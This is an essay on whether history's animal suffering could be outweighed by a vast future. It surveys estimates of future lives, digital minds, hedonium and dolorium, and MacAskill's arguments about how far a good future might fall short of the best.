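These figures assume hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Someone who also values knowledge, art, virtue and deep relationships can count human lives as more valuable. Kahane uses the term Rational Exceptionalism for the view that such goods are far superior to simple pleasures. To change the result in the neuron example, though, these goods would have to make human lives millions of times more valuable than their pleasures alone do, which is a strong claim.

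A more extreme view makes higher goods *lexically* superior, so even the smallest amount of them outweighs any amount of ordinary pleasure or pain. The deficit then disappears as soon as the first higher good exists. Kahane finds this implausible, because it implies that the first handprint on a cave wall made up for hundreds of millions of years of agony. He also thinks that seeing *La Dolce Vita* could not make even a fairly short life of unremitting suffering worth living.

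Other views make the deficit harder to overcome. Parfit suggested that at least a hundred very good lives could make up for one bad life that didn't include long periods of intense suffering. At that rate, a quadrillion bad animal lives would require a hundred quadrillion very good ones, nearly a million times the number of people who have ever lived. Prioritarian views and views that give pain more weight than pleasure have similar effects. On critical-level views, there could be a deficit even if most animals had lives worth living, since such lives still count against the total if they fall below the critical level.

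Kahane extends his doubts to the future, but never estimates how large a good future could be. He imagines our descendants lasting "for millions more years", and his doubts could well be right if they stayed on Earth. By neuron count, a million years with 11 billion people would contain about a hundred thousand times less experience than the past, whereas Newberry's future across the Solar System would contain at least ten million times more than the past. If those lives were good, they could outweigh past suffering even if it counted a hundred times as much as happiness.

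However, any extra weight given to suffering would also apply to the future. The earlier example of 600 good units and 400 bad ones becomes negative on balance if suffering counts more than one and a half times as much as happiness, and a larger future with the same proportions would be worse. Anyone who thinks that happiness can never compensate for suffering would have to conclude that no future could make up for the past.

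The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa argues that evolutionary suffering gives atheists a problem of evil too. He thinks many atheists believe that the world is good overall and that we should be grateful to exist, which is hard to reconcile with so much suffering unless there is something good beyond nature. In *Optimism Without Theism?*, Kahane replies that discovering the world is worse than you hoped is no reason to believe in God. He compares this reasoning to failing an exam and deciding that the teacher must be conspiring against you. The suffering alone also doesn't show that the world is bad overall, since that also depends on how much good there is elsewhere and in the future.

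### Outweighing and justifying

A large enough future could settle Parfit's question of whether the good in history outweighs the bad. Williams asks whether the good could realistically have come about without the suffering. That question needs a different answer, which Kahane tries to give in the second half of his paper.

Kahane first asks whether things could have gone better for the animals that actually lived. There was little room for improvement. If gazelles escape, lions starve, and a species that does well multiplies until food runs short again. A milder climate would have changed which gazelles mated and when, so before long different gazelles would have been born, and the later ones that actually suffered would never have existed to benefit. If most wild lives were bad, the best thing for most of those animals would have been for no sentient life to evolve. Kahane provisionally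 rejects that option, because it would also have removed everything good, and we can't yet rule out that things will turn out well on the whole.

If what matters is total welfare and not who has it, evolution might have gone better with fewer mass extinctions, or by producing a nicer and smarter species than ours. But on Kahane's naturalistic assumptions, every realistic route to intelligent life involves natural selection, and so vast suffering. He concludes that if the world turns out to be good overall, we can regard the suffering in evolution as a necessary evil.

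Veit (2025), in *The role of emotional suffering in the animal kingdom*, takes up Kahane's remark that higher animals suffer fear and distress as well as pain, and asks whether these emotions could be defended as necessary, much as pain often is. Even if they could, that would not make them good in themselves. Kahane accepts that pain is often useful, but useful pain is still bad to feel, and the pain of dying usually comes too late to help the animal.

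Calling past suffering a necessary evil does not mean that causing it on purpose would have been acceptable. Kahane asks whether we would accept a thousand-year Reich that murdered billions of people if a glorious future depended on it, and admits that he struggles with the comparison. He thinks it helps a little that most of the suffering in evolution was spread across very short lives, each of which could contain only a limited amount.

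His argument is also about suffering that had to happen for anything good to exist. Most of the suffering of wild animals alive today isn't necessary in that sense, since intelligent life has already evolved. A huge and happy future could outweigh this suffering without having depended on it.

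## How many lives could a successful Singularity make possible?

Weighted by neuron count, everything that has lived on Earth amounts to roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ human lives of a century each. Whether a good future could hold more than that depends on how many people the stars could support, and for how long. The first estimates were made to study delays in settling space, so they counted the lives lost per century of delay.

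### Lives lost by waiting

Ćirković (2002), in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, estimated the loss from the light that stars waste. A future civilisation could run computers on starlight, but only if it catches the light before it escapes into empty space. Processing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower in colder surroundings. The galaxies of our local supercluster shine at least as brightly as a trillion Suns, and a trillion Suns give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ joules in a century. At the present temperature of space, 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, that could process 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. Ćirković assumed that a civilisation could use a tenth of this, and that a human being amounts to 10²³ bits:

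5 × 10⁷⁰ bits × 0.1 ÷ 10²³ bits per person = 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives per century

The paper's result is probably too high, even on its own assumptions. The 10²³ comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who gave it for a single moment of human awareness, about a second long. If so, the calculation gives seconds of human life, and since a century has about 3.2 billion seconds, the loss is nearer 1.6 × 10³⁷ century-long lives.

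Bostrom had a different objection when he took up the question in 2003. He wanted a lower bound, and no known technology comes anywhere near turning lost starlight into computation that efficiently. He preferred to start from machines that somebody had already designed on paper. One such design, a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology, would draw on a whole star and perform 10⁴² operations per second. He took 10¹⁷ operations per second as a high estimate for a human brain, and assumed that simulating the person's surroundings would not add much:

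10¹³ stars in the supercluster × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain = 10³⁸ people alive at once

If computers could support 10³⁸ people at a time and each lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also gave a biological estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could support a person. Ten billion people around each of 10¹³ stars makes 10²³ people, so delay would lose more than ten trillion lives per second.

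The digital figure requires less exotic hardware than it might seem. A star like the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so the design uses over 100,000 times the theoretical minimum energy for each operation at room temperature. Each simulated person gets about 40 watts, twice what a human brain uses. The two versions differ mainly in how much starlight they use. In the version with ten billion people around each star, nearly all of the light escapes.

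In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave totals for the whole future instead of rates. Newberry reports them as at least 10³⁵ biological lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ if digital persons are possible. The biological figure is based on an average of a billion people per star, fewer than live on Earth now. With 10²⁰ stars, that makes 10²⁹ lives per century, or 10³⁵ over a million centuries.

### From Earth to the affectable universe

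Newberry also had to estimate smaller futures to get an expected number of lives. The table shows the main results, mostly rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Where humanity lives | Duration in years | Biological people at once | Biological lives in total | Total with digital persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 100,000 to 100 million | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 2.5 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
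| Milky Way | 2.5 trillion | 10²⁵ | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe | 2.5 trillion | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The range for Earth comes from disagreement about how long a species like ours should last. Humanity's survival so far suggests that natural disasters would take at least another 87,000 years, on average, to wipe us out. Other mammal species typically last one to ten million years, and mass extinctions happen every 30 to 100 million years. People could destroy themselves much sooner, but Newberry points out that this can take away at most the million years or so that nature allows, whereas getting better at avoiding disasters could add hundreds of millions.

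Newberry assumes that energy limits how many people the Solar System could support. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches Earth, so it could support two billion times as many people as Earth can, most of them in artificial habitats. Such a civilisation would last at least as long as one confined to Earth (a million years), and perhaps until the Sun leaves its stable phase in five billion years. Treating every duration in between as equally likely gives an average of 2.5 billion years.

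The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and new ones will keep forming for about ten trillion years. Newberry halves this duration to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy everything it reached, and halves it again to get an average. The capacity of 10²⁵ seems to be a mistake, since a hundred billion Solar Systems would hold about 10³⁰ people. Settling other galaxies would multiply the number of people by billions but add no time, because stars will stop forming everywhere at about the same time.

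Newberry estimates the number of digital persons by assuming that each uses about 20 watts, like a brain, and that 1 percent of the available light goes to them. In the Solar System, this allows about 10,000 times as many people as the biological estimate. The biological estimate is lower because it scales up from Earth, which receives about 16 million watts of sunlight per person. Nearly all of that sunlight warms oceans and deserts or feeds other species. Digital persons don't need any of these.

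### Why the expectation is about 10³⁰

Newberry's overall estimate is an expected value of around 10³⁰ lives, which is 10²⁴ times smaller than the last entry in the table. It matches the total for a Solar System full of digital persons, so the larger futures must have had almost no influence on it. For the expected value to be that low, the probability of filling the affectable universe with digital persons can be no more than one in 10²⁴, and the probability of even a biological civilisation across the Milky Way can be no more than about one in 100,000.

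Few people could justify being that sure. Newberry calls it too sceptical to think intergalactic travel is nearly impossible, and invites readers to put their own probabilities into his model. Someone who gave the largest future a one in a million chance would expect 10⁴⁸ lives. The 10³⁰ figure is therefore best treated as a cautious estimate, and it doesn't require anyone to reach another star.

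He also considers a much more sceptical reader, who rules out leaving the Solar System, puts the chance of settling it at 1 in 10,000, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital persons. He reports 10²⁸ lives for this reader, but multiplying the inputs gives a number closer to 10²³. Even the lower figure is about a trillion times the number of people who have lived so far.

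### Energy

A civilisation that used its resources better could support more lives. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and a combined power output of 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. One percent of that power could run 2 × 10⁴³ digital persons at any time, at 20 watts each. Newberry's figure of 10⁴⁴ is five times higher, which is close enough for this estimate.

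Starlight is a small part of the energy that matter contains. Over their whole lives, stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light. Matter that spirals into a black hole heats up and radiates 5.7 percent of its mass on the way in, so a civilisation that fed its stars to black holes could get at least 57 times as much energy as the stars would have given off as light. Nobody knows how to do this safely or on such a scale, but it does not require new physics.

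The total mass limits this sort of improvement. Ord gives the energy content of the affectable universe as about 10⁷⁰ joules, of which 69 percent is dark energy, the unexplained energy that drives the expansion of space. That leaves 3 × 10⁶⁹ joules in everything else. A century-long life at 20 watts takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ joules, so converting all the remaining energy perfectly would support 5 × 10⁵⁸ lives. However, 98 percent of matter may be useless because it is either dark matter or gas spread thinly between the galaxies. Without it, the limit is about 10⁵⁷ lives, only a thousand times Newberry's largest estimate.

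### Computation

To go beyond that with the same matter, digital persons would have to run on less power than a brain, which seems physically possible. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature. At room temperature, a computer working at this limit could perform Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations per second on about 0.3 milliwatts, less than a fifty-thousandth of what a brain uses, provided each operation erased only one bit. Real operations erase more bits, and real computers waste most of their energy, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

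A civilisation could also do more computing with the same energy if its surroundings were colder. The universe cools as it expands, and Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the background temperature will be a trillionth of today's. Energy stored until then could power a trillion times as much computing. The temperature stops falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, when the same energy could power about 10³⁰ times as much computing as it could today.

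Taken literally, this would multiply the number of possible lives by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Ord presents it only as an upper bound. It may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold, and other physicists have questioned whether waiting would help at all. The computers would also have to run extremely slowly, since every erased bit warms them up and they take a long time to cool. It seems reasonable to leave this strategy out of an estimate of how many lives to expect, but anyone who calls 10⁵⁴ or 10⁵⁸ the maximum is assuming that it fails.

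### How far anyone could travel

Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This region, called the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those astronomers can currently see. It loses about three galaxies every year. In around 150 billion years, only the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours will be left within reach.

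The radius of the reachable region is proportional to travel speed, so its volume is proportional to the cube of speed. Spacecraft that average 10 percent of the speed of light can therefore reach about a thousandth as many galaxies as light can. This would lower an estimate of 10^54 lives to about 10^51.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation might launch such a journey. It would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, powering machines that mine the planet and put more solar collectors into orbit around the Sun. Those collectors would power more mining, and repeating this in five-year cycles would produce exponential growth and use up Mercury after 31 years. The collectors would then power giant electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at other galaxies.

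Each probe carries a tiny machine, weighing 30 grams, that can build copies of itself and whatever else it needs from local rock. The rest is mostly fuel for slowing down. With fusion rockets, a probe weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80 percent of the speed of light. Sending two to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed would take six hours of the Sun's output. The number of galaxies varies with the type of rocket, from 116 million at half the speed of light to 4.1 billion at 99 percent. (This is well below Ord's 20 billion, partly because the probes coast and gradually lose speed, and partly because the paper assumes fewer galaxies per unit of space.)

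The 30-gram machine is the most doubtful part. Armstrong and Sandberg chose its weight by comparison with seeds and acorns, which build large structures from sunlight and soil. An older, more cautious design for a self-copying probe weighed 500 tonnes. With that payload, the launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, a short delay for a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it.

Growth would have to slow down eventually. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models a civilisation that grows until it uses all the Sun's light, then spreads to other stars until sustaining that growth would require expanding faster than light. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, so at 3 percent annual growth it would reach the first limit in roughly a thousand years. These limits affect how soon a large population could exist much more than they affect how many lives there could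 be over trillions of years.

### What AI changes

An intelligence explosion does not appear in any of these calculations, but the larger figures rely on digital persons and on machines that can settle a galaxy without a crew. Newberry supported the assumption of digital persons with surveys from 2014 and 2016, in which machine-learning researchers mostly expected human-level AI within decades. Those forecasts are now out of date, and they covered what AI could do rather than whether it could have welfare.

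For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about computers capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were 90 percent that such minds are possible in principle, 73 percent that someone will eventually create them, and 50 percent that this will happen by 2050.

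The experts then had to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of that date, and of a trillion within ten. One argument for such fast growth was that a trillion minds, each running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need 10²⁷ operations per second in total, and that much computing power might already be available by then. But opinions varied widely. Even excluding people who answered "never", the average estimate of the time needed to match a trillion humans was almost 500 years. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

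A trillion is less than 1 percent of the 140 trillion digital persons that Newberry thinks Earth alone could power, so these forecasts are compatible with his estimate. But they are weak evidence for the astronomical figures, because early growth would use computers that already exist, while later growth would require people to build power stations and eventually leave the planet.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, made a more detailed forecast for the next few decades. Shiller counts AI systems with visible traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. Estimates based on how people might use them have a median of about 5 million in 2030 and 250 million in 2035. Estimates based on the supply of computer chips go as high as 280 billion by 2050. Many of these minds would be switched off most of the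 time. Shiller assumes a virtual friend would be active for six hours a week, so 28 of them would together run for as many hours as one mind that never stopped.

Shiller also expects demand to run out before computing power does. People want only so many virtual friends and assistants, and companies may find that tools without personalities do most jobs just as well. The cosmic estimates are also based on how many digital persons a star could run, so they are too high if nobody wants to run that many. A civilisation that cared about creating good lives might want to, but one that built minds only when it needed work done could leave most of its stars unused, or spend their energy on computation that nobody experiences.

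AI matters for space travel because it removes the need to send people. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that AI and self-copying machines would arrive "over the next few millennia", after which automation would make the scale of the project unimportant. A Singularity could bring both much sooner. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the allocation of "newly-valuable offworld resources" among the issues the world might have to settle faster than its institutions can manage.

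### Reasons to expect less expansion

A civilisation with the technology to spread to other stars might still stay at home. A probe travelling as fast as New Horizons, which flew past Pluto, would take about 100,000 years to reach the nearest star. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) accepts that faster travel may be possible but argues that the benefits would have to outweigh the costs and risks. A civilisation might not have to move even when its star died, since it could perhaps live on around the remnant.

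If people never leave the Solar System, the total including digital persons falls from 10⁵⁴ to 10³⁰, which is also Newberry's cautious figure. If they spread slowly but don't stop, the loss is fairly small.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, describes an intermediate case, in which a civilisation settles other galaxies only to benefit its home. It would have no reason to settle anywhere that can't send a signal back. If its frontier moves at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the part that can signal home makes up 1/(1 + *v*)³ of the volume it could settle. At 26 percent of the speed of light, this is half. Close to the speed of light, it is an eighth, which reduces the civilisation's possible size by less than one order of magnitude. Olson adds that expansion would continue past this limit if each new colony had its own reasons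 to settle the next galaxy, even if its values had drifted far from those of its founders.

We see no signs of other civilisations, which is some evidence that large expansions are rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Radio signals cross our galaxy in about 100,000 years, and *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) argues that our failure to detect any puts strong limits on how common and long-lived technological civilisations are. If they are usually short-lived, ours may be too, and durations of trillions of years look very optimistic. But if intelligent life hardly ever evolves, we can learn little from the silence about what happens to it afterwards.

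*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that the rare step comes later, when a civilisation on one planet builds an AI-run industry that can extend itself through space. Civilisations that manage this would expand slowly and quietly, so we might not notice them. If this is right, a successful Singularity is the hard step, and the future after one could still contain very many lives.

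Spreading out protects a civilisation from local disasters, but there may be others that no distance protects against. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Toby Ord's point that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If any one system could destroy the rest by setting off something like vacuum collapse, the risk per system would have to be below about one in 10²¹ per century for a galaxy of that size to have a good chance of lasting a trillion years. Newberry's halving for natural vacuum collapse doesn't account for disasters that the settlers themselves might cause.

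Other civilisations could reach some of the galaxies first. Olson leaves them out of his calculation for simplicity, but thinks collisions between expanding civilisations are possible and perhaps quite likely. A Singularity on Earth could then add fewer lives than the affectable universe allows. On the total view, those galaxies would not necessarily be wasted, since the welfare of whoever lived there would count too.

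## How good or bad would those future lives be?

The estimates of up to 10⁵⁴ future lives treat each life as worth one typical human life. But a civilisation that could design minds might make them much happier than any human, or much more miserable. Total future welfare could therefore be far higher than these estimates imply, or it could be negative.

### How much welfare a joule could buy

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) pointed out that life on Earth produces very little pleasure or pain for the energy available. Most of the Sun's output never reaches a nervous system, and brains do many things besides feel. A civilisation could instead build computers solely to turn energy into as much pleasure as possible. Shulman called this hardware "hedonium", and hardware built to produce as much pain as possible "dolorium".

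Even a small amount of either could matter more than everything else. Suppose hedonium produced a billion times as much pleasure per joule as a human brain (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), and a civilisation gave it one millionth of its energy. That millionth would produce about a thousand times as much welfare as all the civilisation's ordinary minds. For a hedonist, the value of a settled galaxy then comes down to

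value ≈ (energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H is the amount of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and D is the amount of pain that dolorium produces per joule.

Shulman's default guess was that H equals D, because pleasure and pain seem to need the same connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. The worst pains people know may be stronger than the best pleasures, but evolution can explain that, since an animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from one mating. An engineer trying to maximise pleasure would have no reason to limit it. If H does equal D, a hedonist would judge the future good as long as it contains more hedonium than dolorium, and even a weak preference for happiness over suffering might ensure that.

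In the comments, a reader, Gwern, objected that horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating peripheral nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution explains this too, because an injury is easy to detect at one spot on the body and most good things aren't. Another reader doubted that either kind of hardware would be common, since groups that used their energy to grow would outcompete groups that used it for bliss. They also thought the amounts of hedonium and dolorium might rise together, because anyone who badly wants hedonium can be threatened with dolorium.

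Knutsson (2017) doubts that "H equals D" has a clear meaning. Comparing the energy efficiency of fear and pride would require a unit of each, and comparing pleasure and pain raises the same problem. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in feeling that a person can notice. But a machine that went through as many noticeable differences in pain as possible might not seem to us to suffer especially badly. Counting neurons doesn't help either, because one would still need to know how much pleasure or pain those neurons produced.

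H could also equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure, because the machine that produces the most pleasure in total might run a huge number of mildly pleasant experiences and no ecstatic ones. Knutsson adds that H and D leave out the cost of making the hardware. If dolorium were cheaper to design and build, equal budgets would produce more pain than pleasure.

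Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure and pain belong on one scale. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* argues that they are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. That would make it easier to subtract one from the other, but it wouldn't show how much energy it takes to produce each. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses the idea, from some Epicurean philosophy, that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone. If so, hedonium could be no better than perfect contentment, and extreme suffering would have no positive counterpart.

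For minds designed from scratch, a reasonable starting guess seems to be that pleasure and equally intense pain take the same energy to produce, but nobody has evidence for this. If pain took a tenth as much energy as pleasure, hedonium (matter optimized to produce pleasure) would need more than ten times as much energy as dolorium (matter optimized to produce suffering) for the total to be positive.

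### Would the good outweigh the bad?

A future civilisation may never build hedonium or dolorium. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz first consider a future much like the present, in which people settle other planets and take animals with them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that human lives are good on average, that farmed animals' lives are probably bad, and that wild animals' lives may well be bad too. Their model gives a positive total if they weight each creature by its number of neurons, and a negative total if they use the square root of that number.

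Taking the square root gives small animals more weight, as it did with energy use, so a human counts for about 930 fruit flies instead of 860,000. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in several of their other assumptions, and changing those could change the sign again.

Their more general argument is based on what future people will want, since advanced technology will let them shape the world as they like. They will probably want some things that we would value on reflection and others that we'd be neutral about, but they are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. Even factory farming exists because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer. If people sometimes aim at good things and mostly cause bad ones by accident, giving them more power should do more good than harm.

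Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that if humans died out, aliens, another species from Earth, or an AI that had escaped human control might settle the universe, perhaps with worse results. This possibility makes human survival look better by comparison, but it doesn't improve the lives in a human future. If settling space is a mistake, Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little hope that our descendants would realize this and decide against it, because the worst futures would mostly be run by people or machines that didn't care.

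Accidental harm can be enormous, though. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would reduce the suffering people cause would have missed the rise of factory farming. Digital minds could be the next case, since people may find it even harder to sympathize with them than with chickens. Good lives may also be harder to create than bad ones. If a good life needs freedom, friendship and understanding as well as pleasure, leaving out any one of these could spoil it, while intense pain can make a life bad by itself. And if no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, as some people think, it isn't enough for future people to mostly mean well.

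*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists arguments on both sides and scores how strongly each supports a positive or negative value for human expansion into space. Reasons for optimism include past declines in violence and poverty, and the benefits of cooperation. Reasons for pessimism include humanity's record of harming people and animals, and the possibility that most future minds will have no power to protect themselves. Some evidence, such as animal farming, supports both sides. People don't farm animals in order to hurt them, which suggests their intentions are fairly good, but they could stop and choose not to.

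Anthis then combined the scores in different ways. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often different methods of combining people's scores gave each result, not the chances of good and bad futures. Anthis recommends taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt".

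The strength of the arguments for a good or bad future also doesn't measure how good or bad that future would be. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of a slightly bad future, worth −1, and a 30 percent chance of a good one, worth +10. Most of the evidence favours the bad future, but the expected value is positive, at (0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 1) = +2.3.

The argument from intentions is probably the best reason for optimism, because it doesn't require the future to look like the present. But it is weakest for minds whose welfare nobody is thinking about, and these could be the majority.

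### A small fraction of a vast future

A future could be one of Sotala and Gloor's astronomical suffering outcomes even if only a small fraction of its lives were hellish. In the earlier estimate based on neuron count, the past equals at most about 10²⁰ human lives, which is one in ten billion of the lives in a future of 10³⁰. If that fraction of future lives were hellish, they would contain at least as much suffering as Earth's whole history, even if every creature in that history had suffered just as badly at every moment. If a year of a worm's life counts as much as a year of a human's, the past is much larger, and about one future life in 500 would have to be hellish to match it.

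Anthis suggests that people might create suffering minds to work in distant parts of the galaxy, or for use in experiments or war games. People might also threaten to torture minds that a rival cares about.

Sotala and Gloor compare the worst of these futures to fates worse than death. In a survey they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients rated dependence on a feeding tube as worse than dying. A civilisation could likewise survive in a state worse than extinction. Later happiness might still make up for a period when unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, but if unhappy lives are the majority across all of time, even a classical utilitarian would want to avoid that future under all circumstances.

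Now suppose that 1 percent of the 10³⁰ lives are as bad as the rest are good. Counting each good life as +1 and each bad life as −1, the total is

(0.99 × 10³⁰) − (0.01 × 10³⁰) = 0.98 × 10³⁰

On the total view, this future is clearly positive and almost as good as one with no bad lives. But it contains 10²⁸ bad lives, a hundred million times the 10²⁰ lives that represent all past experience.

With 99 good lives for every bad one, the total is negative only if suffering counts more than 99 times as much as happiness. More generally, if a fraction *f* of lives are bad, the total is zero when suffering counts (1 − *f*)/*f* times as much as happiness. The table gives totals for 10³⁰ lives, in units of 10³⁰ good lives.

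| Share of lives that are bad | Suffering counts equally | Suffering counts 10 times as much | Suffering counts 100 times as much | Weight that makes the total zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.998 | +0.989 | +0.899 | 999 |
| 1% | +0.98 | +0.89 | −0.01 | 99 |
| 10% | +0.80 | −0.10 | −9.1 | 9 |
| 40% | +0.20 | −3.4 | −39.4 | 1.5 |

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives his personal estimate that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bad things like suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things like happiness. With a weight of 4, the future is positive overall if fewer than 20 percent of lives are bad. With a weight of 10, the threshold is about 9 percent. At Parfit's rate of a hundred very good lives to one bad one, a future in which 1 percent of lives are bad would be slightly negative.

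The example assumes that a bad life is only as bad as a good life is good. If each bad life were ten times as bad, a weight of 10 would be enough to make the total negative.

Counting happiness and suffering equally also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) points out that, on the total view, a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering would be better than a billion galaxies of bliss if the suffering came with enough extra lives that were barely worth living. Giving suffering a fixed extra weight doesn't avoid this result, because adding more of the barely good lives can always make up for it.

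### How far short of the best?

A future could also be good but much worse than it might have been. Forethought's estimate that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 10 percent of the best feasible value rests on two essays by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. One of them, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, defines the "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has 10 percent of that value if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction.

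One proposed "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion people, all very happy and free, with no war and very little animal suffering. Most people would be delighted with it, but it occupies only one solar system. If value is proportional to the resources used, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value that the affectable universe allows.

A civilisation that spread through the universe could still waste most of it without noticing. It might build blissful machines when knowledge and friendship are what matter, or make the opposite mistake. It might also treat digital minds as property, or create far too many people or far too few.

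To show how such mistakes combine, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that a future's value is the product of several factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averaging 0.5, the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best 0.1 percent of futures score at least 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5 percent as much as one at that threshold.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. With two factors, the average product would be 0.25. With five factors that always rose and fell together, because wiser societies did better on all of them, it would be about 0.17.

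MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a few uses of resources to be much better than the rest. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Designed minds might vary far more than human minds. If the best use of a joule produces a hundred times as much value as a typical good use, a universe full of typical happy lives would have only 1 percent of the value it could have.

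### If value levels off

The argument so far assumes that value is linear, so that twice the resources can always produce twice the value. But many people feel that a future could be nearly ideal without filling billions of galaxies. On bounded views, value levels off at some maximum as resources grow.

A maximum on total value makes little practical difference if it applies to the whole universe. The universe is probably so large, and home to so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds. The maximum makes a substantial difference only if it applies to humanity's contribution alone and is low enough for humanity to come close to it.

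It then matters whether one subtracts the bad from the good before or after the levelling off. In the earlier example, subtracting first leaves 0.98 × 10³⁰ good lives, which could be close to the maximum. If one instead levels off the good and the bad separately, with limits of +1 and −1, the good lives come close to +1, but the 10²⁸ bad lives could easily come close to −1, and the total would then be about zero. If the good has a limit but the bad does not, the total is hugely negative.

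MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if a happy society around one star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit on value, an equally bad society around one star gets halfway to the lower limit. A single bad star system among the 10²² in the affectable universe would then bring the total below half of the maximum.

Subtracting the bad from the good first makes a mostly great future much easier to reach. But suppose millions of happy galaxies exactly cancel out a million miserable ones. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that implausible, and conclude that on most reasonable views it is hard to come close to the best feasible value.

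Someone who can't decide between the linear and bounded views could average them. In one example, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal weight on each view, it is worth about 0.53. However, this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view, and other ways of matching up the scales can change which option is best.

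### Would people aim for the best?

Even if very few possible futures are great, one could be easy to reach if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at under 1 percent of what it could be. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) says that considering how people might aim for a great future raised that estimate to nearly 10 percent, and that further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent.

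Losing 90 to 95 percent of the best feasible value would reduce the total by about one order of magnitude, which is small compared with the disagreements about population.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will come to agree on what is valuable, which would be one reason for hope. People agree today that health and wealth are good, but largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who want as much pleasure as possible will want a very different world from people who care about satisfying preferences. AI advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people who start with different values might still reach different conclusions.

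Moral progress may not continue either. Many oppressed groups won their rights partly by protesting, but chickens can't protest, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise is a more likely route to a great future. For example, people who mainly want comfortable lives near home might let others use distant galaxies for whatever is best. But this works only under the right conditions, and threats could destroy much of the value.

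*The Saturation View*, MacAskill's 2026 follow-up, proposes that an experience adds less value the more very similar ones already exist. On the total view and most of its rivals, the best future would contain as many copies as possible of the most efficient kind of happy mind. MacAskill thinks such a future would leave out something valuable.

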